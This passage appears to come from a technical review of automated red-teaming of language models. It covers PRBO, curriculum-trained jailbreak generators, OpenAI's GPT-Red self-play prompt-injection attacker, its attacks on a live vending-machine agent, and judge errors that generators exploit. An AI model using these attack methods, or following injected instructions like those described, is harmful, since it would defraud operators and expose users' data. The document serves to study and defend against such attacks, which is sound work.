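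Suppose the behaviour consists of 1,000 replies, and the target writes each with probability 10⁻⁹, so P is one in a million. If q picks evenly among all 1,000, the ratio p/q is always 10⁻⁹/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, and a single sample gives the exact answer. If q picks evenly among only ten, the ratio is 10⁻⁸ and the bound underestimates P by a factor of 100. If q writes only one, the bound becomes log p(y|x), the reward Li and colleagues used for exact text.

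### When the bound is loose

Subtracting the bound from log P(x) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x)\,s(y)/P(x)}\right]=D_{KL}\!\left(q(\cdot|x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{p(\cdot|x)\,s(\cdot)}{P(x)}\right).$$

The distribution on the right is how the target replies when it shows the behaviour. The bound is exact only if q matches that distribution, so a good q has to show the behaviour in the target's own style. Small mismatches add up over a long reply. An average divergence of 0.05 per token over 200 tokens comes to 10, which makes the probability implied by the bound about 22,000 times too low. A reply from q with a judge's score near zero also drags the average down, and a score of exactly zero makes the bound minus infinity.

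A low value is therefore not evidence that a behaviour is rare. High values also need checking, because an average over a few samples can exceed the true value by chance, and training favours prompts that were overestimated in this way. Re-estimating the value from fresh samples corrects for this.

When the bound is the reward, the generator can raise it by finding prompts that make the behaviour more likely or prompts under which q imitates the target better. Only the first kind reveals a failure, so an auditor still has to test the final prompts on the original target.

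The method also needs more access to the target than CALM does, since CALM learns from replies alone. It requires the probability that the target would have written a reply that came from another model. This is straightforward to calculate with the target's weights, but an ordinary chat interface doesn't provide it. Transluce's targets were Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which all have open weights.

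### An independent test of PRBO

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared PRBO with its own method, which trains a generator against a series of modified targets, starting with one that shows the behaviour readily and ending with the original. The comparison also included training directly on the original target. All the tests involved dangerous requests that the targets were supposed to refuse. A test counted as a success if a single prompt drew a reply from the original target that met every criterion in the judge's marking scheme.

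When one generator trained on eight behaviours together, PRBO did best. On 39 behaviours that the generator had not met in training, the success rates were as follows:

| Target | Direct training | Curriculum | PRBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b-it | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

The result was very different when each generator trained on one behaviour. Burzyński and colleagues chose behaviours that a generator without reinforcement learning had never elicited in thousands of attempts. PRBO's success rate was clearly above zero in only one of 12 combinations of target and behaviour. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12, although its averages ranged from under 1% to 61%.

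This is surprising, since PRBO was designed for rare behaviours. In many of the failed runs, the generator was still refusing to write test prompts at the end of training. Starting from a non-refusing generator fixed that problem, but only one of three runs then found anything. Using groups of 256 prompts instead of 64 didn't help either.

Burzyński and colleagues tested a rival method with their own choice of q, which may have put that method at a disadvantage. But the same kind of q worked well in joint training, so a badly built q is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Joint training may help because the generator learns from the easier behaviours first. Transluce's researchers had suggested this earlier, and it would also explain why direct training did so well on gpt-oss-120b. If this explanation is right, PRBO reduces the problem of sparse reward without removing it, and an auditor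 looking for one very rare behaviour should also train on related, easier ones.

### Tendency or possibility

A prompt found by search proves that the target can show a behaviour, but not that it tends to. *PropensityBench* (2025) also distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a definition of propensity as the tendency to express one behaviour over another. By that definition, a chatbot that usually refuses harmful requests has a propensity not to produce harmful content, even if jailbreaks show that it can produce it.

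How often a behaviour occurs in use depends on what people type. If D(x) is the share of requests that consist of prompt x, the overall frequency is

$$\sum_x D(x)\,P(x).$$

The generator's reward depends on P(x), the probability that prompt x causes a failure, but not on D(x), the share of user requests that are x. Over a billion requests, a prompt that fails half the time but makes up one request in ten billion would cause 0.05 failures on average. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 times but makes up one request in 10,000 would cause 100, yet the generator gets a higher reward for the first prompt. Adding a fluency term to the reward helps only a little, because text that a language model assigns high probability isn't necessarily something that users ask.

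The examples from Li and colleagues vary a lot in how much they reveal about the target's tendencies. The prompts meant to elicit an exact harmful sentence mostly tell the target to reply with that sentence and nothing else. Their success shows that the target will repeat text on request, but it is almost no evidence of whether the target would threaten anyone unprompted. For the misconception about red capes, the generator wrote an ordinary question about the cues matadors use to provoke a bull. The target answered that the cape's movement and colour are both meant to stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. A user could easily ask the same question and be misinformed.

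Another of the generator's successes is doubtful because the target may not have failed. The misconception was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, and the generator wrote a first-person passage by someone who had just been bitten. The target continued in the same style and added details about an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. That counted as a hallucination, but it is also a reasonable way to continue a horror story.

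Transluce's best-known finding is more worrying. Its generators produced what 3Blue1Brown describes as ordinary-seeming prompts, and models responded by encouraging self-harm. In an example that Transluce published, Qwen-2.5 14B endorsed self-injury as a cure for writer's block. When a harm is that serious and a troubled person might write the prompt, a developer has good reason to act on the possibility alone.

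To find out whether a failure found by the search reflects a general tendency, the developer could reword the prompt in the ways people might phrase it and sample many replies to each version from the original target model. If the model fails on most versions, the weakness is broad and users will run into it. If it fails only on the exact wording, the search has probably found an oddity.

Other researchers measure tendencies without searching for the worst prompt. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates scenarios for a given behaviour and reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues vary 12 features of the environment and estimate how much each affects unsanctioned behaviour. Transluce has also moved in this direction, evaluating leading models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations.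 Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that these models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

An average over scenarios can hide the situations where a behaviour is common, which a search would find. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which tests whether AI agents break rules to finish a task, found that rule-breaking was rare overall but concentrated in particular situations. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful affected the rate more than raising the stakes did. An auditor whose scenarios left out useful shortcuts would have reported a lower rate.

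Jones, Tong and colleagues take an approach between the two. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then use the largest probabilities to forecast what will happen over many more queries. For a model with open weights, a bound like PRBO could help to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling, but a loose bound would probably make the forecast too low.

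## GPT-Red and training against defenders that also learn

Most of the generators described so far trained against a fixed target. In *self-play*, the generator and the target train at the same time. When the generator finds an attack that works, the target learns to resist it, so the attack stops earning reward and the generator has to find another. Active Attacks instead alternated between training the generator and retraining the target.

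OpenAI announced GPT-Red on 15 July 2026. Like its forerunner by Beutel and colleagues, GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. According to OpenAI's paper, training GPT-Red was the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

### One round of self-play

OpenAI made most of the training scenarios from tasks that it already used to train its agents, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code. Each scenario has a *threat model* that fixes what the attacker controls. For indirect injections, GPT-Red can change one tool result or a few unimportant files, for example the text of one web page. It can't change how the search tool works or edit files that the user relies on for instructions. A round goes as follows:

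1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them.
3. It submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack stays within the threat model. If it doesn't, GPT-Red's reward is 0.
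5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores both sides, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards for indirect injection look like this in simplified form:

| Outcome of a valid attack | GPT-Red | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The defender carries out the attacker's goal | Reward | No reward |
| The defender resists and finishes its task | No reward | Reward |
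| The defender resists but abandons its task | No reward | No reward |

Because of the last row, a defender can't do well by refusing to read anything, and one side can lose without the other gaining.

GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, where the judge scored how close the defender's reply came to the most harmful possible answer. For this task, OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the harmful content and only asked the defender to translate or rework it. CALM's name task had no such filter.

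Even a short program used as a judge can reward the wrong thing. In one scenario, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms, and the program counted ordinary Chinese text as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this one.

### What GPT-Red can observe

GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text of the tool result or file that it will alter. It can also query the defender a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. This is more information than CALM's generator received or most real attackers would have.

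Only the final attack earns a reward, but information from GPT-Red's earlier queries can improve that attack. Training can therefore reinforce a harmless query that reveals something useful, whereas Beutel and colleagues' method gave the generator no credit for such a query. The final attack is scored on a fresh run of the defender, so an attack that worked once by luck in the trials may well fail on the new run.

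Some of GPT-Red's strength comes from being able to use the replies to its earlier queries. OpenAI tested an attacker with no red-teaming training, comparing a series of queries made one after another with the same number of independent attempts. The attacker succeeded more often when it could use earlier replies, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

### Why there are many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that adding defenders with different strengths helped, because it gave the attacker an incentive to find out what each one was vulnerable to, as in the earlier example with two hidden system prompts.

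OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor them. That is plausible, but trial and error could produce the same pattern. An attacker that keeps revising its attacks until one works will end up with attacks that suit the current defender, even if training never taught it to probe.

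In smaller runs, OpenAI tested the effect of training the defender while the attacker tried to make it break a higher-priority instruction. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist an approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender, including early ones, so the attacker kept what it had learned as it adapted to the latest defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to collapse, although OpenAI doesn't give figures for this comparison.

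Defenders trained by self-play also became more robust to attacks they had not trained on than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could query the defender and revise its attacks.

### Success against people's attacks and a live vending machine

OpenAI's most quoted result comes from its own copy of a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the target was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

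Not all of that difference is due to self-play. GPT-5.5 had no red-teaming training, yet it roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote one attack without querying the target, and it did much better when it could query. GPT-Red did better still. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 given the same access therefore isolates the effect of training. OpenAI also warns that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is generally better than people at red-teaming, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not.

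A second test supports the claim that training helped. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both could carry lessons from one task to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

The third test was on a live system, an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system but incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and its *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. It practised on a simulated copy, where it could send attacks and observe the agent's tool calls, before attacking the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals:

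- cutting the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50
- ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50
- cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says that new safeguards are being tested.

GPT-Red could make mistakes on the simulated copy without anyone noticing and without affecting the live agent. Its attacks then had to work on the live agent despite any differences from the copy. OpenAI says the copy closely mirrored the real deployment, so the trial is good evidence about an attacker who can build or obtain an accurate copy, but weaker evidence about one who can't. The trial also covered only one system, and OpenAI reports no human or GPT-5.5 attempt on it for comparison.

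### How much more robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used the trained GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also says that Sol kept its general capabilities and didn't refuse legitimate requests more often.

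The sixfold figure compares two models that probably differ in many ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The earlier model may also have trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, which OpenAI has used since GPT-5.3 according to its announcement, or since GPT-5.2 according to its paper. The smaller self-play runs are better evidence that this kind of training improves robustness, but they can't show how much of the sixfold improvement came from such training.

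The failure rate also depends heavily on which attacks are in the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failure rate reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct attacks of the "fake chain-of-thought" class | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red attacking in the copied competition | Under 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| Strong or unfamiliar indirect attacks kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

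A *chain of thought* is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Attacks of the class in the second row had succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, so 4.1% is a large improvement. The results in the last row are the least reassuring. For one of those tests, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Other tests used whole datasets, or a whole domain, left out of GPT-5.6's training. Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors, and the tests didn't include the additional safeguards used in deployment. Even so, the model alone was much less robust to these attacks than the 0.05% figure suggests.

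GPT-Red had also finished training before it supplied the attacks for GPT-5.6, so it had no chance to adapt to that model. The 0.05% therefore measures how well GPT-5.6 resists a fixed attacker that it trained against. An attacker that trains against GPT-5.6 could do better.

### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that its skills don't reach real attackers. This also stops outsiders from repeating the experiments. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has released neither the model nor the details of its training recipe.

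Press coverage adds little independent evidence. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) includes interviews with the researchers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who finds the results "very promising" but thinks human expertise is still critical. The article also reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and limited in attacks that use images. OpenAI plans to train it more on both and says human testers will cover the gaps.

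OpenAI presented the fake chain-of-thought class of attacks as a new discovery by an early version of GPT-Red. After publishing its story, MIT Technology Review added that a second team, unconnected to OpenAI, had contacted the magazine about this. OpenAI's paper says that GPT-Red found the attack independently and credits other researchers with finding it at about the same time. The other researchers' finding at least confirms that the weakness is real and that people can find it too.

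### A safety guarantee, and its conditions

Researchers have tested self-play more openly on smaller models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the result without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

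A theorem about a simpler version of the game motivates the method. The judge gives each answer a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. A plain refusal scores 0. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Under the theorem, the defender's answer to every possible prompt at such an equilibrium scores at least 0, which counts as safe.

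The proof takes two steps. Let V be the average score at equilibrium.

- The defender could always refuse and score 0, so V ≥ 0.
- The attacker could switch to any single prompt x. If the defender's average score on x were below V, switching would help the attacker, which can't happen at equilibrium. So the score on every x is at least V, and therefore at least 0.

The theorem covers prompts that the attacker never writes, which testing cannot do. But its conditions are strong: "safe" means safe according to the judge, and the attacker must be able to switch to any prompt at all. If the defender samples its answers at random, the second step of the proof limits only the average score. Answers to an unused prompt could score 0.5 four times out of five and −1 the fifth time, averaging 0.2. That average satisfies the proof if V is 0.2 or lower, even though one answer in five is harmful.

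Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is hard in practice, and they add further rewards to the game they use in training. A trained model can remain far from the guarantee. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, self-play cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 86.4% to 48.9%. Against an automated attacker that plans over several messages, the attack success rate on the same model fell only from 88% to 80%.

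Self-play still worked better than training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. On the same WildJailbreak test, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after training on fixed attacks. Both versions also had extra training in ordinary conversation. The improvement remained when Liu and colleagues checked it with judges that had played no part in training. But all five models they trained became slightly or moderately less willing to answer harmless requests worded like attacks.

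The attacks produced under self-play were also 17.8% more diverse, by embedding distance, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The difference in strategy was larger, with one tactic accounting for 86.3% of attacks against the fixed defender and none exceeding 30% under self-play.

### Attack diversity retention

Other researchers have found that training the defender doesn't prevent collapse. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that GRPO can train both sides effectively but tends to reduce the variety of attacks, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. Tava set out to reproduce this loss and defined a measure for it, *attack diversity retention* (ADR):

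$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

Here d_b(u) is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same harmful request b, after u updates of the generator. The denominator is the same quantity for the untrained generator. Tava sampled eight attacks per request, which gives 28 pairs. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as the untrained generator's, and a higher value means that they are more varied. In the second of the three runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, giving an ADR of 0.60.

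ADR fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 for fresh attacks sampled at the end of the three runs, while success rose. Part of the fall may be due to length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When attacks of similar length are compared, the ADRs are 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is still a fall, but a smaller one.

The measure gives little information about which strategies survive. At the end of the first run, 79% of successful attacks belonged to one family. In the third run, four families each accounted for between 17% and 32%, yet the two runs had almost the same ADR. The measure also compares only attacks on the same request, so, like Beutel and colleagues' diversity reward, it doesn't detect tricks that the generator repeats across requests.

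In the follow-up study, Tava found that attacks became more alike across requests as well as within them. The average distance between attacks on different requests fell from 0.232 to 0.136 with a learning defender, and to 0.124 with a frozen one.

That study found that a learning defender delayed the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it, whereas Liu and colleagues found that diversity stayed high throughout self-play. The strength of the defender could explain the difference. Tava's defender received only about 12 small training steps after every two generator updates, and late in the run 57% to 65% of attacks still got past it. A defender that learns so slowly does little to stop the generator from earning rewards by repeating the same attack. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved, so repeating an attack earned less reward. Tava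 notes that the effect of training the defender more is untested. The two studies also differ in their models, rewards and instructions.

If this explanation is right, training a defender alongside the generator works only when the defender learns fast enough that old attacks stop earning reward, but slowly enough that the generator still succeeds sometimes.

### The cold start

Yin and colleagues call the lack of any early success to learn from the *cold-start problem*, and they give the probability that a group of attacks provides a training signal. Suppose the generator writes K attacks for one task and each succeeds independently with probability s. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, so the chance of a useful group is

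$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With K = 16, this gives:

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Chance that the group is useful |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

A target that is too weak is therefore as unhelpful as one that is too strong. Larger groups help with a strong target, but they take a lot of compute. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group would need about 1,600 attacks per task to have an 80% chance of being useful.

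The average success rate alone can be misleading, because tasks differ in difficulty. If every task has a 10% success rate, 81% of groups are useful. If one task in ten always succeeds and the others never do, the average is still 10%, but no group is useful. Tava's runs show a milder effect. Early in training, about 4.2% of attacks succeeded, which would make half the groups useful if all requests were equally hard, but the actual share was 39%.

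A *curriculum* of increasingly robust targets can avoid the cold start. Burzyński and colleagues used modified versions of one target, while Yin and colleagues used different existing models. Before each stage, they froze the generator, measured its success on the possible next targets, and chose the most robust one it could still sometimes break. Those successes give training something to reinforce, and the improved generator may then break a target that had resisted every earlier attempt.

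The steps between targets can't be too large. Yin and colleagues trained a generator with 4 billion parameters against GPT-5.6-Terra, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, and measured how often at least one of ten attacks worked. Training directly against Terra gave 0%. A curriculum with a suitable intermediate target reached 45.0%, but leaving that target out reduced the result to 1.6%.

These experiments are also the closest thing to an outside check on GPT-5.6's robustness. After training on the full curriculum, the generator succeeded with a single attack 18.3% of the time against Terra and 69.6% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna. The test included the kind of task the generator had trained on. On shopping tasks, which were not in its training, the rate against Terra was 7.9%. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's headline results, which are for Sol, on different tests and with a higher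 reasoning setting. But they show that a failure rate of 0% against one trained attacker is poor evidence of robustness, because the same target can fail often against an attacker that trained in a better order.

Self-play can act as a curriculum too, since the defender starts out weaker and improves alongside the generator. OpenAI expects each more robust GPT model to provide a better training signal for the next GPT-Red. That seems right only if GPT-Red still succeeds sometimes. If a new training run compared groups of 16 direct injections and began at the 0.05% success rate reported for Sol, fewer than one group in 100 would contain a successful attack to learn from. Allowing several queries before each final attack would raise the success rate, and including weaker defenders would let some attacks keep earning rewards. But success against weaker defenders would help with Sol only if the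 attacks, or the skill of finding them, carried over.

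## Measuring success, diversity and the judge's errors

OpenAI's failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol counts single attacks. An attacker who can keep trying cares more about the chance that at least one attack works. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.0005, the chance of at least one success in K = 1,000 attempts is about 39%. Papers use "attack success rate" for both the per-attempt rate and the chance of at least one success in K attempts, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

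### Success per attempt and per scenario

Converting one rate into the other also requires knowing how much the success rate varies between scenarios. Suppose attempts succeed half the time in one scenario out of 1,000 and never in the others. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.05%, but after 1,000 attempts at every scenario, the attacker has succeeded in 0.1% of them, instead of the 39% expected if every scenario had the same 0.05% rate.

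Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily published comparisons mix the two rates. Huang and colleagues had reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for a gradient search. For their own attack, they sampled 392 replies to each request and had the judge assess only the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. For the gradient search, they sampled one reply per request. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, an attack given 392 replies would succeed about 98% of the time.

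Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that experiment. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the success rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance of success where they had almost none. With repeated sampling, a small chance per reply makes at least one success likely.

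They also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. The judge marked at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. A trained generator that gets many attempts per scenario should therefore have to beat repeated plain requests as well as a single one.

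Some of those 160 requests were not harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A judge that correctly detects whether the target complied will still count helpful answers to harmless requests as failures.

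### Wording, meaning and coverage

Self-BLEU is high when prompts share word sequences, and embedding distance, usually one minus the average cosine similarity, is high when their meanings vary. *Set coverage* counts kinds of failure instead of comparing texts:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{kinds of failure with at least one confirmed example}}{\text{kinds of failure on the auditor's list}}.$$

Three harmless prompts show how the first two measures can disagree:

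1. How do I bake bread at home?
2. How do I fix taps at home?
3. What is the recipe for a homemade loaf?

The table uses shared two-word sequences as a simple version of Self-BLEU. The embedding distances are invented but plausible.

| Pair | Shared two-word sequences | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1 and 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.6 |
| Prompts 1 and 3 | 0 of 6 | 0.1 |

Prompt 2 is nearly a copy of prompt 1 in wording, while prompt 3 is nearly a copy of it in meaning. Neither measure of similarity depends on the target's answers, but coverage of the auditor's list does. Suppose the list contains bad baking advice and bad plumbing advice. If the target gets both wrong, prompts 1 and 2 cover the whole list, while prompts 1 and 3 cover only the baking half. If the target's advice on taps is sound, prompt 2 adds nothing to coverage, even though it differs in meaning from prompt 1.

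Average distance is also a poor measure of how many different ideas a generator produces. A generator that repeats ten unrelated prompts has an average distance of about 0.9, because two random samples are the same prompt a tenth of the time. With 1,000 unrelated prompts, the average only rises to 0.999.

Perez and colleagues checked Self-BLEU against three other measures of variety, including how evenly the generator used different word sequences. With the largest generator, all four measures ranked the six methods in the same order. This agreement is good evidence that Self-BLEU measured repeated wording correctly, but it isn't evidence about variety in meaning, because all four measures count words.

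Self-BLEU also rises with the number of reference texts, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close match. Perez and colleagues compared each question with 1,000 others, while Hong and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of 100 prompts, so the values in the two papers aren't comparable. Hong and colleagues also included only prompts whose replies passed a toxicity threshold. This stops a generator from getting credit for varied prompts that don't work, but a method with very few successes can still look diverse, as ordinary reinforcement learning did on one of their targets.

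Measuring coverage requires someone to list the kinds of failure in advance. If reviewers instead name each kind as they encounter it, a standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the rough probability that the next prompt will reveal a new kind. For example, if 1,000 prompts produce 40 kinds of failure, 15 of which occur only once, that probability is about 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. The estimate applies only to further prompts from the same generator.

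### Queries, other targets and people

A success rate measured after training leaves out the queries used in training. If training takes 40,000 queries, as in Hong and colleagues' chatbot experiments, and raises the success rate from 4% to 40%, the average number of queries per success falls from 25 to 2.5. Training then saves queries overall only after about 1,800 successes. It will save queries for a developer who wants thousands of examples for safety training, but it may not for an auditor who wants ten different failures, especially if the trained generator's successes are all alike.

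Training a generator is easier to justify if it also works on other targets. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the system under test, from transfer attacks, developed on another one. To measure transfer, researchers have to freeze the generator and give it no feedback from the new target. Transfer can be poor, as with the REINFORCE generator that Lee and colleagues trained, whose prompts were mostly useless against other targets. The original target's developer can still use such prompts to find and fix weaknesses, but poor transfer is a reason not to describe the generator as a general red-teamer.

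Judges can distort transfer results too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in its own style, and both of the study's judges often misclassified them as harmful. This rarely happened with other models. Attacks would therefore seem to transfer unusually well to Claude 2.1 even if they had no effect.

It is unclear what counts as an equal budget when comparing a generator with people. Perez and colleagues used 2,598 questions from each method because people had written that many opening questions for the BAD dataset. The final samples were therefore the same size, but the generator had learned from replies to 500,000 earlier questions, while the people had never used the Gopher chatbot. In Hong and colleagues' pilot study, 16 people had five minutes each and wrote 100 prompts in total. At that pace, writing the 40,000 prompts of a training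 run would take more than 530 person-hours.

A fair comparison would give people and the generator the same target and the same feedback, then plot failures found against queries sent, including the queries used to train the generator. A second plot of failures against cost would also be useful, because a prompt written by a person costs far more than a generated one. The generator could easily find more failures per dollar but fewer per query.

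### False alarms when failures are rare

All these measures depend on the judge. Suppose 1% of a target's replies are real failures. The judge detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies. Out of 10,000 replies, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless replies | 198 | 9,702 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged replies, or 31%, are actually harmful. The judge looks accurate on each kind of reply, but there are 99 times as many harmless replies as harmful ones, so it wrongly flags 198 of them. The reported failure rate would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%.

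Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the expected measured rate is

$$A=d\,\alpha+f(1-\alpha),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac{A-f}{d-f}.$$

The second form, a rearrangement of the first, can correct a measured rate if we know d and f. In the example, it gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 1%. When failures are rare, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If the false alarm rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of 0.4%.

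Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In one of their examples, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge detects 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The first system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

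Training a generator makes the problem worse, because the false alarm rate stops being fixed. An average of 2% could mean that the judge makes a random mistake now and then, which a generator can't exploit. It could also mean that the judge always misjudges one particular 2% of harmless replies. A prompt that reliably produces such a reply earns a reward of 1 every time. A prompt that causes a real failure 30% of the time earns about 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. With a KL weight of 0.1, if the reference model is equally likely to write both prompts, the ideal generator prefers the useless one by a factor of

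$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1-0.27}{0.1}\right)\approx 1{,}500.$$

The measured success rate then rises while the share of real failures falls. Hong and colleagues' classifier probably made this kind of mistake when it misclassified polite replies, and some of the matches on CALM's word list were probably mistakes of the same kind.

Missed failures cause a less visible problem. If the judge never detects some kind of harm, the generator gets no reward for prompts that elicit it and learns to write other kinds. Perez and colleagues consider missed failures worse than false alarms, since people can discard false alarms later. They suggest lowering the threshold for flagging a reply, which catches more real failures but also raises more false alarms. A lower threshold makes sense for choosing which replies people should review, but it is risky for a training reward because the generator can exploit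 the extra false alarms.

### Building the judge from the target's own outputs

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object to starting with a ready-made judge. They argue that if a classifier can already recognise the failures, a developer could use it to filter the target's training data or answers, and red-teaming would add little. Hong and colleagues reply that generating answers until one passes the filter takes a lot of compute, and that sometimes none will pass. The stronger part of the objection is that a classifier trained on other data may not recognise the ways in which this particular target fails.

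Their method has three steps:

1. **Explore.** They sample many outputs from the target and group them by the target's internal activations at the last token. They then draw equally from each group, so that unusual outputs get a fair chance of selection.
2. **Establish.** People label the selected outputs, choosing the labels to suit what they see. The researchers train five classifiers on these labels and use them together as the judge.
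3. **Exploit.** They train a generator, GPT-2-large, with PPO to write prompts whose completions the judge marks as harmful.

The reward in the last step has a second term for diversity, which measures how far apart the prompts in a batch are in embeddings taken from the target's activations. Two prompts with different wording count as similar if the target represents them in much the same way. That seems a better basis for comparing attacks than wording, though it requires access to the target's internals.

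**Toxic text.** The first experiment used GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion parameters). It measured success automatically, with an existing toxicity classifier in place of the human labellers. The classifier marked less than 1% of the model's unprompted sentences as toxic. Prompts from two trained generators raised that share to an average of 31%.

This shows that the three steps can work together, but not that people would agree with the result. The stand-in both supplied the training labels and scored the final completions. It also counted anything with a toxicity probability of at least 0.1 as toxic, which is a low threshold.

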